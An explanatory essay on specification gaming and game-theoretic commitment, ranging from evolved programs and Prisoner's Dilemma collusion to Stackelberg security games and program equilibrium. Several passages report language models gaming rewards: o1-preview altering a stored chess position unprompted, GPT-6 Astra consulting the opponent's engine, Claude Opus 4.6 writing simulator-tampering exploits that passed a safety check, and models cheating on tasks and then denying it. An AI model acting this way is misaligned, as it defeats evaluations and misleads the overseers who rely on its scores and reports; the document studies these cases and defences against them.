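*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' stories about evolved programs that surprised them. In one, students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an infinitely large board. Most entries searched ahead for good moves, but one was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, and its move encoding let it choose squares extremely far away. It evolved to open with such a move, which won many games because the other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and forfeited.

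A program that stores the board as a square grid needs 10^12 squares to include a move a million rows and a million columns away, while one that stores only the occupied squares needs one more entry. The tactic therefore overfits to opponents that store the full grid, and it wastes a move against any others. Whether this was cheating is debatable, since a distant move on an infinite board breaks no obvious rule, but the wins don't measure how well the network could get five in a row.

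### A team that fed points to one entry

In 2004, researchers recreated Robert Axelrod's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. Every entry played every other, and the highest total score won. The organizers invited researchers to submit multiple entries.

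*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes four teams of 28 players submitted by a group from the University of Southampton. Each player opened with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. When an ordinary member recognized its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected. Ordinary members always defected against outsiders. The winning leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, copying the opponent's last move.

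Southampton submitted 112 of the 223 entries, according to *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, an account by a rival team, Slany and Kienreich. In the league without random errors in players' moves, Southampton took the first three places. Its winner scored 117,057, 16 per cent more than the best outside entry. (Rogers and colleagues give a margin of 13 per cent, probably for the league with random errors.) In matches of 200 rounds, 27 teammates could give their leader up to 27,000 points. An outsider who answered their defections with defection would get about 5,400 from them. The difference of 21,600 is larger than the winner's 16,446-point lead over the best outside entry.

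Rogers and colleagues also tested small teams against 18 standard policies, with one move in ten going wrong at random. Without a team competing, tit-for-tat came sixth. The table gives average points per round.

| Team size, including the leader | Leader | Ordinary tit-for-tat in the same tournament | Best outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.207 | 2.347 |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.168 | 2.298 |
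| 4 | 2.503 | 2.133 | 2.256 |
| 5 | 2.568 | 2.103 | 2.218 |

After its opening moves, the leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, so its advantage came almost entirely from its teammates, who also lowered everyone else's scores.

The tournament scored every match correctly, and its rules allowed teams. The flaw was that an entry's total depended on how many allied entries were in the field. Slany and Kienreich had submitted more than 10,000 clones of one of their own helpers, but the organizers let only one play. They estimate that 100 more helpers would have given their leader 196,291 points, against 137,057 for Southampton's leader.

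Changing the format didn't reliably solve the problem. One proposal was to repeat the tournament and remove the lowest scorer each time, which should eliminate the team members who sacrifice themselves. But with random errors, those members scored well because they kept cooperating with one another while other players began retaliating. Across three alternative formats, teams of five still won 55 to 100 per cent of tournaments.

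Identifying the colluders is also difficult. In a 2005 league that allowed only one entry per team, Slany and Kienreich noticed two weak entries that seemed to be helping the winner. But those entries also helped Slany and Kienreich's own program, which had no arrangement with them. Slany and Kienreich also argue that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding. Organizers could avoid having to detect collusion by ranking entries on their results against a fixed panel of opponents, which would remove any help from teammates. If the panel were public, though, entrants could overfit to it.

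### Gathering and Cleanup

Language models that write policies as code can go further and change the game itself. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a study first released in March 2026 and later revised, examined this risk in policy synthesis, the method that Hennes and colleagues used to produce best responses. The study uses two games on a grid, each with ten agents and 1,000 time steps:

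- In Gathering, agents earn a point for each apple they collect, and apples grow back after 25 steps. An agent can hit a rival twice with a beam to remove it for 25 steps.
- In Cleanup, apples grow back only if the agents keep a nearby river clean. Removing waste costs the agent that does it a point, but everyone benefits. Agents can also pay a point to fine a rival 50 points and remove it for 25 steps.

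All ten agents run the same program, so the model has no separate opponent to beat. The program receives each agent's number, which allows it to give agents different jobs. The model writes a program, sees its average reward and revises it three times. In some runs, it also sees four social metrics:

- Efficiency is the group's total reward per time step.
- Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same.
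- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards, so it is higher when apples last.
- Peace is the average number of agents still in play.

These metrics helped most in Cleanup, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's efficiency averaged 2.75 with them and 1.79 without. Gallego explains that having too few cleaners can produce the same low reward as having too many. The metrics distinguish the two cases because too few cleaners reduce sustainability, while too many reduce equality. But there were only three runs with the metrics and three without, and their results overlapped.

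In a separate test, Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to analyze the simulator and write programs that would exploit it for reward. The model produced five attacks without further guidance. The attacks were possible because each program receives the live simulator as an input and can both read and change it. An automatic check blocks dangerous operations such as network access, but all five programs passed it.

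Two attacks changed agents' positions or status, and three overrode the rules for how waste and apples appear. One agent in Cleanup ran the attack while the other nine ran an ordinary program, either a simple one that walks to the nearest apple or an optimized one that also cleans the river. The table gives the attacking agent's reward.

| Attack | Among simple programs | Among optimized programs |
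| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 104 |
| Changing agents' positions or status | 34 to 103 | 103 to 1,000 |
| Overriding the rules for waste and apples | 765 to 1,000 | 765 to 1,000 |

The largest increase in reward was 59-fold among simple programs and 9.6-fold among optimized ones. In both cases the agent earned about 1,000, or one apple per step, the most it can collect. The multiples differ only because an honest agent earned much less among simple programs than among optimized ones.

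The social metrics also improved under some of the attacks. When one attack filled the map with apples, efficiency among simple programs reached 5.99 and sustainability 500.5, compared with best averages of 2.75 and 433 for honest Cleanup programs. An efficiency of 5.99 means the group earned 5,990 points. The attacker took 999, so the other nine agents averaged about 555 each without playing any better. An attack that removes rivals should reduce the peace metric, but one that gives everybody more apples produces scores that resemble those of excellent cooperation.

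Gallego found no exploitation of the scorer without the adversarial prompt. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the main experiments included only 24 runs with revision, each with three rounds, and the ordinary prompt told the model to use only the variables and functions it listed. Gallego leaves open whether exploits would emerge without a request for them.

The May 2026 follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), doesn't change this finding. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions that another model used to write policies. Opus could not change the simulator, the scoring or the safety check, and Gallego scored the results on new random seeds. An inspection of the final versions from all 12 runs found no gaming of the score. The closest thing to it was ordinary overfitting, when Opus wrote examples so detailed that the other model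 effectively copied them, and the copied policies did poorly on the new seeds. The inspection covered the rewritten prompts and tools, and Gallego left adversarial objectives to future work.

### Chess against an engine that the models couldn't beat

In an experiment that TIME reported in February 2025, Palisade Research told seven language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. Two of the models tried to tamper with the game without an adversarial prompt or any hint from the researchers. OpenAI's o1-preview did so in more than a third of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in roughly a tenth, though only o1-preview ever succeeded, in a small share of games. In one game, it changed the stored position in its favor, and the engine resigned.

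o1-preview was told only to win, and it wrote that this did not necessarily mean winning fairly. It arguably followed the instruction too literally, as does any optimizer that maximizes a badly specified score. The tampering rates are approximate. o1-preview's fell between early tests and the final study, possibly because OpenAI had changed the model, and two newer OpenAI models didn't tamper at all.

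Later tests involve a different shortcut, asking the opponent's own engine for moves. *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, published by echohive in September 2026, describes two such tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testers told Astra in the prompt that the test measured its own chess ability and that only a win would score, but did not explicitly forbid using the engine. Astra used it in 18 of 20 games in a test by Goodhart Labs, and in 3 of 10 in echohive's version, which ran the model with different software. The rate therefore seems to depend heavily on the setup.

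echohive then added a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity, and Astra used the engine in none of ten games. All ten ended in defeat. If the agreement had no effect, the three earlier cases would still all fall in the group without it about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that it worked.

Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to find loopholes it wasn't asked to look for. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to score well in simulated institutions. In 32 of these, they used real rules as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. The trained model found 61 per cent of those loopholes. Sampling from the original model with the same budget found 54 per cent, so training added only a little to what the model could do.

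### Instructions, patches and restricted access

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behavior and warned of automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught five models cheating on similar tasks, and that most denied it when asked. Newer models may need less restraint, since *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the latest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

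Developers can also patch each flaw as it appears, but the search may then exploit another. In one case that Lehman and colleagues collected, physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model did not rule out. They patched the model, but the algorithm found another physically impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

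A more general defence is to restrict what the program can touch. Gallego mentions three standard methods:

- Give the program a read-only view of the game.
- Compute a fingerprint of the simulator's state and check it for unauthorized changes.
- Run the program in a separate process, so that it cannot reach the simulator's memory.

Gallego warns that restricting access to the game state would make programs less expressive, because the access that made the attacks possible also lets programs find shortest paths and divide up territory. For these games, the loss should be small, because those tasks only require reading the state, whereas the attacks change it. The simulator could give the program a fresh copy of the state for every decision, which comes to 10,000 copies in a game with ten agents and 1,000 steps. A program could even alter its copy to try out plans.

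Restricting what a program can read has a greater drawback, because it can block useful strategies. A complete copy of the simulator might include its random number generator, which would let a program predict events that are supposed to be random. Designers can prevent this by listing exactly what the program may see, but they may leave out something useful. In Gallego's follow-up, agents used the simulator's step counter to take turns cleaning in three of the four Cleanup runs that aimed to help the worst-off agent. With Gemini writing the policies, the worst-off agent's average reward rose from −159 to 290. The original Cleanup prompt does not list the step counter among the variables a program may use, so a strict list based on that prompt would probably have ruled out this solution.

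None of these methods would have helped the tic-tac-toe programs, which crashed because of a move they received in the normal way.

### Re-running the policy under independent rules

If a program's advantage comes from an error in the evaluator, it should disappear in another evaluator that has the same rules but different code. A test could work like this:

1. Have someone write a second referee from the rules alone, without seeing the first one's code.
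2. Freeze the program and its opponents, and run each in a separate process under the new referee.
3. Compare the program's average score under the two referees.
4. Repeat the comparison with a few simple handwritten programs, to see how much scores change for innocent reasons such as different tie-breaking.

If the optimized program's score falls much more than the other programs' scores under a second evaluator, most of its gain probably came from exploiting the first evaluator. If its score holds up, it has probably found a real weakness in the opponent, though it may still lose to held-out opponents.

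A new referee would not expose every exploit, however. The answers in the table follow from how each exploit works, not from actual tests.

| Exploit | Would the gain survive a new referee? | What else would remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distant tic-tac-toe move | Yes, if the opponents' software stays the same | Opponents that store only occupied squares |
| Prisoner's Dilemma team | Yes | Opponents from outside the team |
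| Altered Cleanup simulator | No | Nothing more needed |
| Altered chess position | No | Nothing more needed |
| Advice from the opponent's chess engine | Yes, if the player can still reach the engine | Blocking access to the engine |

The second referee also can't show which rules are right. The first attack on KataGo won by getting it to pass too early under computer scoring rules, and any correct implementation of those rules would confirm the wins. The ring attack is more clearly a legitimate counter-strategy, because it doesn't depend on how the game is scored.

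Liu and colleagues used a language model as their simulator and checked whether the model they were training had exploited the rules or just the simulator's preferences. The model being trained could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, so they concluded that its loopholes were in the rules. Testing with a second simulator would take more work but provide stronger evidence, because training can favor plans that suit a particular simulator even if the model can't predict its scores.

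A separate test can also fail if programs behave differently in it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to eliminate self-copying programs that had mutated to copy themselves faster than their parents. He measured each mutant's speed in an isolated environment that always used the same inputs. The programs evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. When he randomized the inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population. Similarly, a game evaluator could use the second referee for a random share of the ordinary scored games, without telling the program which referee is in charge.

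## Airport patrols: committing to a policy the opponent will see

Most of the optimizers described so far studied someone else's policy. A player whose own policy will be studied has to choose it knowing that the opponent will see it and respond. Police at Los Angeles International Airport were in this position in 2007, since an attacker could watch where they set up checkpoints before deciding where to attack.

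In game theory, the leader is the player who commits first, and the follower is the player who observes that commitment and responds. If both play optimally, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Revealing the probabilities or the move

An observer may know the probabilities in a mixed policy (one that randomizes) without knowing which move the player will draw from them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who announces that they will choose each move with equal probability still breaks even on average, but one who shows each throw in advance loses every round.

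The minimax theorem implies that publishing an equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game doesn't lower a player's expected payoff below the equilibrium value. The player can't guarantee more than that value by publishing, because no policy has a higher worst-case payoff. A player who publishes any other policy risks losing that policy's full exploitability.

### When it pays to be seen

In other games, a player can gain by letting the opponent see its policy. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*, give this example, with the row player's payoff first:

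| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, the row player prefers top whatever the column player does. The column player therefore plays left, and the row player earns 2. If the row player instead commits to bottom, the column player's best response is right, and the row player earns 3.

The row player does better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If it plays top with probability p, the column player earns p from left and 1 − p from right, so it prefers right when p is below one half. The row player then earns 3 + p. When p is exactly one half, the column player is indifferent, and the row player earns 3.5 if the column player chooses right.

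This only works if the draw stays hidden. A column player who saw each move in advance would answer top with left and bottom with right, and the even mixture would earn the row player only 2.5. The commitment also has to be binding, because once the column player has chosen right, the row player would rather play top every time. A column player who expects that will choose left.

In general, the leader can find the best commitment by computing, for each of the follower's moves, the best mixture among those for which that move is a best response. Each calculation is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Here, the best mixture that leads to left earns the leader 2 and the best that leads to right earns 3.5, so the leader chooses the mixture that leads to right.

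### An optimal commitment can be overfitted

The row player earns 3.5 only if the column player breaks a tie by choosing right. If the column player chooses left, the row player earns 1.5, less than it would get without committing. If the row player instead plays top with probability 0.49, right becomes strictly better for the column player, and the row player earns 3.49.

But at 0.49, if the column player chooses left, it loses only 0.02 while the row player loses 2. An observer estimating the probability from past play would need about 10,000 rounds for 0.49 to be two standard errors below one half. At 0.4, about 100 rounds would be enough, and the row player would still earn 3.4.

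A mistake about the follower's payoffs can do just as much damage. Suppose the row player wrongly believes that the column player earns 2, instead of 1, at bottom and right. It would calculate that the column player prefers right as long as p is below two thirds. It would therefore play top with probability 0.66 and expect to earn 3.66. The real column player would choose left, and the row player would earn 1.66. Like the poker counter-strategies, this commitment is tuned to a model of the opponent and does badly when the model is wrong.

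### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes software that applied this theory at the airport. Police began using ARMOR in August 2007 to schedule checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November to assign dog patrols to terminals. They had previously alternated checkpoints from day to day, so anyone who knew the pattern could predict which would be active the next day.

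In the checkpoint game, the police choose which roads to cover. An attacker sees the probabilities but not the day's draw, then chooses a road or decides not to attack. The payoffs depend on the damage an attack via that road could do and the chance of catching the attacker, which is lower in heavy traffic. The game is not zero-sum, because even an attacker who gets caught may gain publicity. The police don't know what kind of attacker they face, so the model includes several types, each with its own payoffs and probability. With several types, finding the optimal commitment is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. ARMOR's solver still handled four types and 784 possible assignments of patrol dogs within 80 seconds.

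Suppose there are two checkpoints for three roads, and roads A and B are much more important than C. Pita and colleagues suggest that ARMOR might cover A and B on 70 per cent of days, A and C on 15 per cent, and B and C on 15 per cent. Road C would have a checkpoint on 30 per cent of days. Officers can override the schedule, but if they always ruled out C, the checkpoints would be on A and B every day and an observant attacker would use C. The software therefore warns officers when an override conflicts strongly with the calculated probabilities.

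The evidence that ARMOR improved security is limited. In simulations, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR did better than six assigned uniformly at random, scoring 1.37 against −1.47 on one day. But an optimal commitment can't do worse than another policy in the model for which it is optimal, so this result measures the gain if the model is right but doesn't test the model. The schedule was not very sensitive to the assumed mix of attacker types. With two types, the probabilities hardly changed as one type's share rose from 10 to 90 per cent.

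The airport police gave positive feedback on ARMOR and made several arrests at its checkpoints, typically of people bringing weapons in by car. Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment, so the old schedule might have led to the same arrests. The arrests also don't show how attackers respond to a schedule they have watched.

### Followers who make mistakes

In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) used human subjects to test the assumption that attackers are perfectly rational. Subjects chose one of eight doors to rob, three of which had guards, and earned or lost 15 cents per point. Before choosing, they saw either zero, five or 20 earlier guard placements, or the exact probability of a guard at each door. The 218 subjects played 2,960 games in total.

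In one set of payoffs, the optimal commitment would have earned the defender 0.39 if subjects had chosen the door the theory predicted. Only five of 40 chose it, even when they saw the exact probabilities, and the defender averaged −2.19. Ignoring the attacker's payoffs and maximizing the defender's worst case would have guaranteed −1.63. Pita and colleagues chose three of their four sets of payoffs so that small mistakes by the attacker would hurt the defender, so these losses don't predict what would happen at the airport. The fourth set was zero-sum, where an attacker's mistake can only help the defender.

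Their alternative, COBRA, makes two changes to the follower model:

- The follower may choose any move whose expected payoff is within ε of the best, and the leader prepares for the one that hurts it most. In the two-by-two game with ε = 0.2, the leader would play top with probability 0.4 or just below.
- The follower's estimate of each probability is partly a guess that all the leader's moves are equally likely. If the leader has n possible moves and the true probability of one is x, the follower perceives α/n + (1 − α)x. A follower who has seen nothing has an α of 1.

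The second change can backfire. In the version of the two-by-two game where the column player actually earns 2 at bottom and right, a column player who has seen nothing assumes even odds and plays right, so the row player can play top every time and earn 4. If the column player has in fact been watching, it plays left and the row player earns 2.

COBRA generally did better in the experiments. In the two sets of payoffs where mistakes hurt most, a version with a fixed α beat every other method when subjects had some information about the guards. In the third set, the optimal commitment was significantly better than COBRA when subjects saw the exact probabilities. COBRA then came out ahead, −1.35 to −1.5, with a new value of α and 40 new subjects. Since Pita and colleagues tried this value only after COBRA had lost, I want to see it tested on new payoffs too.

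COBRA treats every move within ε of the best as equally possible. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, assumed instead that followers make costly mistakes less often. In their quantal response model, the follower chooses move i with probability

e^(λUᵢ) / Σₖ e^(λUₖ)

where Uᵢ is the move's expected payoff. If λ is 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. In the two-by-two game with λ = 5, playing top with probability 0.49 earns only 2.54, because the column player chooses left almost half the time. The best commitment is to play top with probability 0.21, which earns 3.11. In a similar guards-and-treasure game with online workers, defender policies based on this kind of model outperformed COBRA.

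A later method called MATCH then beat quantal response without predicting the attacker's choice at all. It limits the defender's loss from any mistake to a fixed multiple of what the mistake costs the attacker. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded with a better model of the attacker. They replaced the expected payoff in the formula with a simple score for each target:

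−9.85 × (probability of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty)

The penalty is a negative number. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of a guard reduces a target's appeal about as much as removing 2.7 points of reward. Nguyen and colleagues fitted the weights to the choices of 33 people in ten games. On 100 other sets of payoffs, the model's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary quantal response.

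Defender policies based on the new model beat MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and lost in one, with no significant difference in the other eight. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same scores and tuned its loss limit, the new policies won in only five sets and lost in three. Much of their advantage therefore seems to have come from the new model's description of human choices, which also improved the more cautious MATCH.

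They also tested the model on current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit, without refitting the weights. These experts were more rational than the online workers, but the model still did better than assuming perfect rationality and, to a lesser extent, better than MATCH. This is evidence that the model had not simply overfitted to online workers, though the experts were playing a game for small stakes.

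Real attackers may also change their behavior after a success or failure. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticizes models fitted to past attacks for ignoring this adaptation.

### When the follower learns

An opponent who doesn't know the leader's policy may learn to respond to it over many rounds. A learner's regret is the amount it would have earned by playing the best single move in every round so far, minus the amount it actually earned. A no-regret learner's average regret per round falls to zero.

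Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a leader can earn almost its Stackelberg payoff per round against any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's moves is redundant. The leader repeats a commitment that makes the right move strictly better for the learner than any other. Every wrong choice then adds to the learner's regret, so they must become rare.

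The size of that incentive determines how long this takes. In the two-by-two game, suppose the learner's regret after T rounds is at most √T. If the leader plays top with probability 0.49, each choice of left reduces the learner's expected payoff by 0.02, so the learner could choose left in up to 5,000 of the first 10,000 rounds. This guarantees the leader an average of only 2.49 per round. Playing top with probability 0.4 guarantees 3.3, because the learner loses ten times as much each time it chooses left. After a million rounds both guarantees are 3.39, and beyond that the guarantee for 0.49 is higher.

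Deng and colleagues also showed that a leader can sometimes earn more than its Stackelberg payoff by changing its policy over time. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, which means that they almost always choose the move with the highest total payoff so far. A leader who knows this can steer the learner. In their example, which I have simplified by setting one small payoff to 0.01, the leader chooses the row:

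| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The best fixed commitment earns the leader 0. If the leader plays bottom more than half the time, the follower chooses middle and the leader loses 2. Otherwise, the leader averages at most 0 whichever column the follower chooses.

But suppose the leader plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500, against a learner that always chooses the move with the highest total:

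1. During the first 500 rounds, left builds up a total of 5 for the learner, right stays at 0 and middle falls to −500. The learner plays left, and the leader earns 0 per round.
2. Once the leader switches to bottom, left loses its lead within about six rounds.
3. Right now has the highest total. Middle earns 1 per round but needs the whole second half to climb back to 0, so the learner keeps playing right and the leader earns 2 per round.

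The leader earns almost 1 per round over the whole match. The learner earns about −1 in total, and its best single move would have earned 0, so it has almost no regret. Yet it would have earned 494 more if it had played middle whenever it played right. A stronger standard, no swap regret, rules out this kind of loss. It requires that the learner could not have gained much by replacing one move with another every time it played that move. Deng and colleagues proved that a leader can't earn more than its Stackelberg payoff per round in the long run against a learner that meets this standard. The same limit holds for any no-regret learner if it has only two moves, as in Conitzer and Sandholm's example, or if the game is zero-sum.

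In this example, the learner's update rule is a disclosed policy, and the leader's sequence of moves is tuned to it and overfitted. An opponent who best-responded to the leader's current move would answer top with left and bottom with middle, and the leader would average −1.

Finding the best such sequence is hard in general. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence. The result covers a wide class of mean-based learners and holds even if the leader can randomize. It concerns the worst case, in games that can grow with the number of rounds, so a leader may still find a good sequence in a small game, as in the example.

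In zero-sum games, steering is easier but gains the leader much less. A leader can best-respond to the learner's current mixture in every round, and the learner's regret limits how much any other sequence of actions could add. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) compare the leader to a penalty taker facing a goalkeeper who learns from past kicks. The kicker can exploit the goalkeeper's adjustments by alternating between sides. Under suitable conditions, the total gain over T kicks grows at least as fast as √T, even if the goalkeeper's information is noisy, but the gain per kick shrinks to zero.

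### How the order of disclosure selects an equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which player discloses an equilibrium policy first. If there are several equilibria, the players can take their policies from different ones and still be in equilibrium (Duke University lecture slides). All the equilibria have the same value, so the players don't need to agree on one.

In a variant of the earlier example, the two drivers prefer different sides of the road. Both still earn 0 if they choose different sides. If both keep left, the first driver earns 2 and the second earns 1, and if both keep right, the payoffs are reversed. Both outcomes are equilibria, and so is a mixture that earns each driver two thirds. If the first driver visibly commits before the second chooses, it picks left and the second follows, so the other two equilibria are no longer possible. If the second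 driver commits first, both keep right. If each commits to its preferred side without waiting for the other, both earn 0.

Commitment can also lead to an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, the only equilibrium is top and left, with payoffs of 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player. When the row player commits to top with probability 0.49, the payoffs are 3.49 and 0.51, so the column player is worse off for having seen the policy. If the column player commits first instead, the row player still prefers top, so the column player chooses left and the payoffs are again 2 and 1. Neither player has to go first if both submit programs that can read each other's code.

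## Prisoner's Dilemma and Coin Game: programs that read each other

When one player commits first, only the follower's policy can depend on the other player's. If both players submit programs, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves, each policy can depend on the other. A player can then make a conditional offer, such as cooperating only with programs that cooperate in return.

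The players in this game choose programs instead of moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. Switching programs can lower a player's payoff in a way that switching moves in an ordinary game can't, because the other program can read the new code and respond to it.

Conditional offers can be circular, though. If each program runs the other to find out what it will do, neither finishes. Researchers have avoided this by having programs compare their source code, search for proofs about each other, or run each other with a small chance of stopping.

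Most of this work uses a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium without disclosure. The examples below use the earlier payoffs: 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea of programs that read each other to a 1988 paper by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave it a formal definition and a very short example, a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

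If both players submit this program, both cooperate and earn 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither player can gain by switching. Nobody can exploit the program, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate too.

But if one player adds a space at the end of a line, the texts no longer match, so both players defect and earn 1, even though the program's logic hasn't changed. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a C++ version and a Python version would defect against each other. This is an extreme form of overfitting to an opponent. As with the driver who learned to keep left, the identical pair is in equilibrium, but each program fails with a partner that differs in a way that shouldn't matter.

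### The folk theorem for programs

The same trick supports many other outcomes. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as possible:

vᵢ = min over π₋ᵢ of [ max over πᵢ of uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ]

Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium exists for every outcome that the players can produce by randomizing independently, provided each player gets at least its threat point. Each player submits a program that contains every player's agreed probabilities and a punishment for each possible deviator. The programs play as agreed if their texts match, but if one player's text differs, the others hold that player to its threat point. Such results are called folk theorems, and the usual ones need a repeated game so that players can punish deviations later.

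In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player's threat point is 1, so all the outcomes in this table are program equilibria.

| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | Always | 3, 3 |
| Half the time | Half the time | 2.25, 2.25 |
| Always | Half the time | 1.5, 4 |
| Never | Never | 1, 1 |

Once player 2 has submitted the matching program, player 1 has no reason to reject the lopsided outcome, because any other program would earn at most 1. But if each player submits a program with the lopsided outcome in its own favor, the texts differ and both earn 1. Disclosure therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a program that always defects does so whatever program it faces, and no opponent can do better than defect against it.

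In a two-player zero-sum game, the theorem adds no new equilibrium payoffs. One player's threat point is the value of the game and the other's is minus that value, so only one pair of payoffs gives both players at least their threat points.

### Cooperation by proof

A program can avoid depending on its opponent's exact text by reasoning about what the opponent does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and otherwise defects. FairBot searches for proofs of any length, so no computer could run it. Critch analyzed programs that only consider proofs up to k symbols long. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the limited version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

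It isn't obvious what DUPOC does against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to require a proof about a proof about a proof, without end. In fact both cooperate if k is large enough. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955:

1. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate.
2. If P has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so P is true.
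3. The proof system can itself verify step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can prove P. A version for proofs of limited length shows that the proof of P fits within k symbols.

DUPOC never cooperates with a defector as long as the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Its choice also doesn't depend on how the opponent's code is written. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when it could earn 5 by defecting.

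Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than DUPOC. If "both copies defect" has a short enough proof, both copies find it and defect, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

The outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved it for a particular proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the two programs turns each into the other, so they must make opposite moves. A defector can't exploit DUPOC, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, for every k.

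Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an example from the 2022 paper, in which a program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch, Dennis and Russell said this program would cooperate with one that always cooperates. But if the program finds a proof, it defects, which makes the statement true because its condition is false. The statement is therefore self-fulfilling, and with a large enough k the program defects against everyone. A computer has checked all these proofs.

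Proof-based programs have trouble when they need to prove that another program's search fails. PrudentBot, also from the 2014 paper, exploits unconditional cooperators. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. DUPOC does defect against that program, because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, but proving that the search fails may take more than k symbols. Whether a length-limited PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC, or even with its own copy, depends on an unsolved problem about proof lengths.

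The search is finite but would take far too long to finish in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs would do without running them.

### Cooperation by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that needs no formal logic. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

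When two copies meet, each run has probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends after an average of 1/ε programs (20 if ε is 0.05). The last program cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent. More generally, he shows how to turn policies for repeated two-player games into single-round programs that keep many of the policies' properties.

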